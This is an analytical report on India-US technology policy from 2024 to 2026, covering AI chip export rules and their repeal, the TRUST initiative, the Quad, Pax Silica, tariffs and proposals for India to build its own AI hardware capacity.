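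American officials had reason to be cautious, because India has bought Russian weapons for decades and kept up its relations with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Some in Washington feared that sensitive technology would leak. Chaudhuri and Bhandari nevertheless argued for easier licensing. The Validated End-User scheme partly addresses the concern, because approval depends on a particular buyer's safeguards rather than on India's foreign policy as a whole. The hardest cases are companies that work with both American and Russian technology. Hindustan Aeronautics, the intended Indian partner in the jet engine deal, has built Russian-designed Sukhoi fighters under licence. A low refusal rate doesn't show whether the company keeps the two kinds of work apart, but inspectors could check.

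### Caps on AI chips

Three months after the October paper, the debate shifted from individual licences to national quotas. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions, as the law firm Kelley Drye (2025) explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*.

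In effect, the exceptions sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could not buy them at all. India was in the large middle tier, whose members could buy chips up to a limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set that limit in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, rather than in number of chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when officials were drafting the rule, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country was allowed 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s,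 the figure most people quoted.

Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer of them fit within the allowance. An executive from an American chip company said in April 2025 that the limit would be roughly 17,000 next-generation chips. This implies a TPP of about 46,500 per chip, nearly three times that of an H100. 17,000 of the new chips provide the same amount of computing as 50,000 of the old ones, so the lower number does not make the cap tighter. But a fixed allowance might have hurt India as its demand for computing grew.

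India could also import some chips outside this allowance. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its cap to 100,000. Larger buyers could apply for a new form of Validated End-User status, so the scheme that Chaudhuri and Bhandari had wanted to expand became a way around the quotas.

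This status set a different limit for companies based in the United States or its closest partners, which could put no more than 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing power in any one country outside the first tier. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in India, more than the whole national allowance. The limit would have mattered most to a company that wanted to make India one of its main bases.

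### A sound purpose and an unwelcome tier

On 10 April 2025, Carnegie India brought together companies, lawyers, researchers and officials from both countries at its Global Technology Summit to discuss AI infrastructure under TRUST, the successor to iCET. Reporting on the discussion in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) called the rule's rationale "sound", since it aimed to stop chip smuggling and to prevent companies from moving AI training infrastructure to adversarial countries. But they found general agreement that Washington should revise the rule, and the predominant view in India was that it would hold back American companies' plans to build there.

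Chaudhuri and Mohanty made two recommendations to the Trump administration. The first was to base the caps and tiers on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. India had the same basic allowance as Iceland, which was obviously unfair. Population is a reasonable guide to how much computing a country might need, but not to the risk of smuggling, which was the reason for the caps. Friendliness is more relevant to that risk, but they do not say how officials should measure it. By some measures, India's ties to Russia would count against it.

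The article's second recommendation was to simplify the requirements, on the grounds that most of the relevant firms already had safeguards against smuggling and the offshoring of AI training. This is the weakest part of its case, because it offers no evidence that the safeguards work, and the companies at the meeting had an interest in saying that they do. The warning that India would soon reach its cap also came from a chip executive, and the article gives no estimate of Indian demand to support it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which were among the companies most affected by the 7 percent limit, fund the Carnegie India programme that published the article.

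Participants also felt strongly that export controls should exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The AI Diffusion Rule had already exempted these models, since its model controls applied only to the most advanced closed ones. Participants still wanted the two governments to say formally that open models would remain free of controls, so that Indian developers could build on American ones without fearing a later restriction.

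In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* quotes the official reasons, which were that the rule would have burdened American companies and "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by putting them in the second tier. India shared the diplomatic complaint, but so did dozens of other governments and much of the American industry. The April meeting may have added to the pressure, but there is no sign that it was decisive.

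After the announcement, India faced no cap, but the rules remained unsettled. The text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months while officials declined to enforce it. In December 2025, The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* reported that Chaudhuri was cautiously optimistic about what would replace it. He pointed to large investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had just announced in India and said a pragmatic system of controls would be essential for the country to become a hub for data centres.

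### The rules for India in December 2026

An American company can now sell advanced AI chips to an ordinary Indian buyer without a licence, and no national cap applies. This follows from Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. (The new rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", the term that a presidential order substituted for artificial intelligence.)

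The United States still requires licences for chips going to certain countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), these are the countries in Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The American government added those five because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted. India is not one of the five, and it is not in any D group in the Bureau of Industry and Security's official table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

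Part of India's freedom here comes from a reform made more than a decade before iCET. After the agreement between Obama and Singh, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed India from Country Groups D:2, D:3 and D:4. If India were still in D:4, its chip purchases would need licences today.

Some sales to India do still need a licence:

- The buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a D:5 country, a group that includes China. This requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that it had never stopped enforcing it.
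- The seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies from those places with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, or some 260 of the newer chips in the executive's example. Online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.
- The buyer is on the Entity List, or another restriction on users or uses applies.

The second requirement is new, and it can also apply to an Indian data centre after the chips have arrived. An operator that later starts renting out that much computing power to a Chinese-owned customer must get a licence. One that was already doing so before the rule came out has 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Operators with several linked sites may have to count the sites' combined computing power towards the threshold.

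These controls are still meant to stop chip smuggling, a purpose that Chaudhuri and Mohanty had called sound, but without the quotas to which India objected. India's position could still change, because the rule is interim, with public comment open until 19 January 2027, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Officials say the test is the risk of diversion, so India could be added despite its partnership with Washington if there were evidence that chips were being diverted through it.

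## TRUST, the Quad and Pax Silica, 2025–2026

Donald Trump and Modi announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) in Washington on 13 February 2025, a month after the Biden administration put India in the middle tier of its AI chip rule. Singh (2025), in *TRUST and Tariffs*, called it "essentially a rebranded iCET". The two governments kept the work on semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, defence and space, along with INDUS-X, the programme for defence start-ups. They added energy and the supply chains for critical minerals and pharmaceutical ingredients. A new platform, INDUS Innovation, would copy the INDUS-X model in space, energy and other civilian fields.

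In *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, Chaudhuri (2025) writes that officials on both sides had looked for gaps in iCET and tried to fill them. He judged that iCET had done least in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. The new leaders also wanted quick results, and he counted five places where their joint statement called for delivery "this year".

The two countries shared an aim in pharmaceuticals, but their interests could diverge. Both depend on China for the active ingredients in medicines. ThePrint reported that the leaders planned to encourage investment in Indian manufacturing capacity for these ingredients, "including in the US". Shruti Sharma, a Carnegie India research fellow, argued in a chapter of *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, a collection by Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), that moving production to America would be slow and expensive when India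 already had plants that met American standards. She suggested starting with two or three priority products at existing American plants. She also wanted guaranteed purchases, because Chinese producers could undercut any new supplier on price.

Elsewhere, American officials said little about China. Under Biden, the rivalry with Beijing had given them a reason to push through jet engines, chip plants and drones for India. Chaudhuri found that Trump's officials presented TRUST as purely bilateral, and he could not tell where India now stood in the White House's strategy. Bhandari was more confident, writing in the same collection that the second Trump administration was not "transactional" on China and was keen to separate American supply chains from Chinese ones. Chaudhuri's doubts have held up better. In May 2026, Jaishankar's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* described Trump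 as more conciliatory toward China and cited his visit to Beijing that month.

Chaudhuri also reported that the joint statement "hinged in large part" on a trade agreement. The White House's second test for India was to change its nuclear liability laws so that private companies could build reactors there. India's parliament rewrote those laws in December 2025, but the trade agreement has proved much harder.

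### Advisers or deputies

The two national security advisers had led iCET, and by April 2025 there was some discussion of having their deputies lead TRUST. Chaudhuri wrote that this "would be a mistake". He thought the ministries would take TRUST more seriously if the people in charge plainly spoke for Trump and Modi. Deputies would have less authority when asking for the same licences and rule changes.

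This argument depends on the advisers having enough time and staff. Mike Waltz, the American adviser, postponed a visit to India planned for April 2025, and in May Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over his post while keeping his own. Singh wrote in June that the National Security Council was reportedly depleted and that other departments were not yet fully staffed. He suggested taking TRUST forward for the time being through "functional-level interactions", meaning meetings between the officials who handle each subject.

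That is close to what Chaudhuri had warned against seven weeks earlier. Both men thought only intense attention from the top would clear bureaucratic logjams, but Singh was planning for a period when India might not get it. Chaudhuri got the arrangement he preferred, at least on paper. The Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser still describes the two advisers as jointly steering TRUST on its web page *US - India TRUST Initiative (formerly iCET)*.

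### The missing AI roadmap

The central promise of TRUST was a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure", due in 2025. It was to set out how to finance, power and connect data centres in India that used American technology, and how to supply them with chips. Chaudhuri and Amlan Mohanty, a technology lawyer and nonresident fellow at Carnegie India, published proposals for the roadmap after the April 2025 meeting that led to their criticism of the chip caps.

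Their section on electricity is the most practical. Companies at the meeting wanted cheap, reliable and renewable power, but complained of poor distribution and limits on how much green energy they could use. Some participants favoured small nuclear reactors, which Chaudhuri and Mohanty ruled out for the near term because they are expensive and take six to seven years to build. They proposed special zones with stable transmission, geothermal energy, imports of American natural gas, and incentives for the state-owned manufacturer BHEL to make transformers, which were in short supply.

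They also wanted a single office to approve data centres and the energy projects that serve them. Indian public banks would help pay for advanced chips, and the American government's development finance agency would also invest.

On data, they took up the companies' objections to draft Indian rules that would have required some data to stay in the country, and asked the government to open more of its own datasets. Participants had criticised AI developers for not explaining what they train their models on. The proposed remedy was to certify that a system is fair or fit for a particular use, which would let developers keep their training data secret. Certification might help a hospital choose a diagnostic tool, but it would not help a publisher find out whether a developer had used its books.

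The last proposal was a joint statement in favour of open-weight models. Many Indian developers were already building on them, and official support was meant to steer developers towards "trusted" American models and away from others that were just as easy to get.

The two governments do not appear to have published the roadmap. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser writes that milestones "were expected by end 2025" but doesn't say whether they were met or provide a document. Officials may have agreed on parts of the roadmap privately. In September 2026 the United States was still working with New Delhi on closer AI cooperation, according to India New England News' *US Calls India an 'Extraordinary Opportunity' for AI Cooperation* (2026).

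Companies built data centres anyway. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) attributes the boom to a 20-year tax holiday and to state governments' concessions on land, power and duties, all of which India could offer without an agreement with Washington. Rhodium also found that much of India's domestic computing capacity sat unused, even at subsidised rates. Nearly all the April 2025 proposals aimed to increase supply. The proposal most likely to increase use was support for open-weight models, which received only a few sentences.

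### Tariffs and the 2024 forecast

In October 2024, Chaudhuri and Bhandari predicted that tariffs were "unlikely to have a long-term effect" on technology ties. Six months later, their colleagues and sources were treating a trade deal as a condition for much of the rest of the partnership, and the two had largely come to agree.

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a "reciprocal" tariff of 26 percent on Indian goods. He soon suspended it, and India hurried to finish the first part of a trade deal before the tariff could return. Singh noted that steel, aluminium and car products already faced tariffs of 25 to 50 percent, and that Trump kept claiming India had offered to cut its own tariffs to zero, with no sign of what India would get in exchange. Trump also angered the Indian government by repeatedly saying he had mediated the ceasefire between India and Pakistan that May. Singh still expected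 India to withstand this volatility, as it had in Trump's first term.

In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. The two governments announced an interim trade deal in February 2026, with tariff changes on both sides, but they have not signed it. US Supreme Court rulings and new broad American tariffs then put the terms in doubt, as The Week's *US, India on cusp of trade deal* (2026) explained in June. On 3 November, IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted that the agreement on the White House's list was still unsigned.

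India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said on 18 November that the talks were nearly finished but signing would have to wait for Washington's new tariff framework (webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary*, 2026). The delay makes sense for India, which wants lower tariffs than rival exporters in South and South East Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs*, 27 November 2026) and can't judge a rate until it knows what they will pay. Washington has promised India an advantage over its competitors, according to Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026).

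Tariffs can also harm technology projects directly. Bhandari noted in April 2025 that the United States had exempted chips sold on their own, but that most chips arrive inside larger products such as servers. Mexico had an exemption under its trade agreement with the United States and Canada, so a company might prefer to assemble chips there rather than in India. Attracting chip assembly plants had been India's main success under iCET.

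There is little sign of that damage so far. Micron started production in Gujarat, and the United States dropped its chip caps. Free Press Journal's *US, India Join Forces To Strengthen Global Undersea Cable Security* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries were working together on undersea cables under the TRUST name. The forecast has held up reasonably well for companies and technical cooperation, though "long-term" is too vague to judge after two years. The dispute disrupted meetings between the leaders more than the forecast suggested, most clearly in the case of the Quad.

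### The Quad's summit moves to Manila

The leaders of Australia, India, Japan and the United States set up a working group on critical and emerging technology at their first Quad summit, held online in March 2021. Its early work included technical standards, telecoms equipment and supply chains. Four countries have an advantage over two in this work because a common standard is worth more when more buyers and manufacturers adopt it.

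The Quad was marginal to Carnegie India's work on TRUST. *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* mentions it mainly as the occasion for a visit by Trump. Tejas Bharadwaj's chapter on space adds one proposal, that India and the United States use data from NISAR, their joint radar satellite, to build services for other Indo-Pacific countries, which would complement the Quad's existing plans for space. Carnegie India's authors have also asked the Quad for common standards for lunar exploration. These projects are sensible, but they don't amount to a view of what the Quad should do about technology that India and the United States could not do by themselves.

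Chaudhuri expected Trump to visit India for a Quad summit in the last quarter of 2025, and people involved in TRUST wanted the AI roadmap ready by then. The summit did not take place. Trump declined to travel without a trade deal, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026). Jaishankar also blames Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military leaders, and mentions American defence disputes with Japan and Australia.

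The foreign ministers met in New Delhi instead, on 26 May 2026. Their technology plans, set out in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), were modest: work on standards for next-generation communications, a workshop on digital identity, and a Track 1.5 meeting on training people to write standards. The ministers were more ambitious about supply chains, announcing a framework for coordinating investment in the mining, processing and recycling of critical minerals.

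The Quad leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, for the first time in two years. They endorsed an AI "Accelerator" that their foreign ministers had announced earlier. It is meant to coordinate and pay for access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific. The leaders also promised closer work on cybersecurity and a forum for business leaders in early 2027. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) gives no budget for the Accelerator. Business Standard's editorial *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026) argued that the meeting did little to change the Quad's limited place in American strategy.

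### India joins Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. India was not among the countries that signed or took part when it began in December 2025, and some Indians worried that their country had missed a chance to shape the semiconductor industry. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that India would receive an invitation. India signed in February, on the last day of the AI Impact Summit. In May the Quad's ministers welcomed Pax Silica as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda".

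Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, argues that the Indian press misread the declaration as a club for chipmaking countries. He counts seven uses of "artificial intelligence" in the text and one of "semiconductors". The word count is weak evidence, because any AI supply chain needs chips. His better evidence is that the State Department described Pax Silica as an AI initiative from the start, and that the signatories promise trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. He sees Pax Silica as a way for Washington to spread American AI and keep Chinese technology out.

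On this reading, American policy towards India had reversed in little more than a year, from limiting its access to chips to competing for its business. But Bhandari doesn't really answer his own question of what had changed since December. One likely factor is the interim trade deal, which the two governments announced in the same month India signed. He mentions only the deal's strict rules on where goods come from, which he thinks will help India look trustworthy.

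Bhandari mainly asks the United States not to press countries to adopt its technology, or at least to assure them that it will not be "arbitrarily withdrawn". He expects India to keep hedging against dependence on America even if India excludes Chinese suppliers. He also acknowledges that India brings little to the arrangement. Its computing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips, and its companies may well choose cheap Chinese hardware over Indian equipment. One exception is electrical gear for data centres, where Indian firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers. He welcomes the declaration but advises readers to "hold our applause" until the details are clear.

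At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced $50 million for PaxPass, a platform that would verify cargo and use AI to assess its risks so that trusted goods could move faster. He also announced a training programme with Stanford called the Foundry School, as ANI reported in *US-India AI Partnership* (2026). By then the wider American campaign for trusted AI supply chains involved 35 countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). PaxPass could speed up deliveries that Washington has already allowed, but it does not protect India if Washington decides to stop one.

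### "Build, Not Buy"

That risk became real in the same month, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the return of Anthropic's withdrawn models to 1 July. India had signed Pax Silica four months earlier, but the order still applied to Indian nationals.

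In *Build, Not Buy*, published on 31 July, Bhandari (2026) uses the episode to attack what he considers an unexamined assumption in Indian policy, that the country will always have access to foreign chips and models. He adds that Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about forty organisations in April, none of them Indian. He also feared that a future administration could bring back the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington had not yet formally removed. Washington has since removed it, but could still write a similar rule.

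The article doesn't mention TRUST or Pax Silica, but it strongly suggests a loss of confidence in what such agreements can guarantee. In March Bhandari wanted assurances from Washington, but by July he wanted India to make something that other countries could not easily do without.

Bhandari compares India's AI mission with its semiconductor mission. The AI mission had a budget of about 104 billion rupees, including 46 billion for computing power, and by late 2025 it had assembled around 38,000 AI chips against a target of 10,000. Bhandari credits it for this but says that buying chips is not the same as building an industry. Cheap access for start-ups doesn't change the price India pays for the hardware, and he likens it to subsidising a bus that runs on an expensive toll road. He prefers the approach of the semiconductor mission, which published few papers and got factories built.

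Bhandari's model is ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only maker of machines for printing the most advanced chips. In the 1990s it was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon, but it took on a problem that looked too difficult and expensive, working with the lens maker Zeiss and later with Intel. For India, he suggests advanced packaging, which places memory and processors very close together so data has less far to travel. India could begin with interposers, the layers that connect the chips in a package. These need only an older 65-nanometre process, and he expects few problems with American export controls.

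Packaging is a realistic place to start, since India already has assembly plants, but it is a poor source of leverage because it is easy to enter. If India can make interposers with an older process, so can many other countries. ASML is also an awkward example. After its machines became indispensable, the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop it from selling the best of them to China, so its position brought political pressure as well as bargaining power.

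In March Bhandari called raw computing power India's main bottleneck, but Rhodium found in October that much of the country's domestic capacity was idle. Both claims could be true if Indian developers need larger or newer systems than the ones available to them, or if too few of them have products that need so much computing. In the second case, the money would do more good spent on developers and customers than on hardware, wherever it was made. Bhandari's packaging proposal could still make sense if domestic demand is weak, because India could sell the components abroad. But India would then have to win foreign customers on price and quality, and he does not estimate what that would cost.
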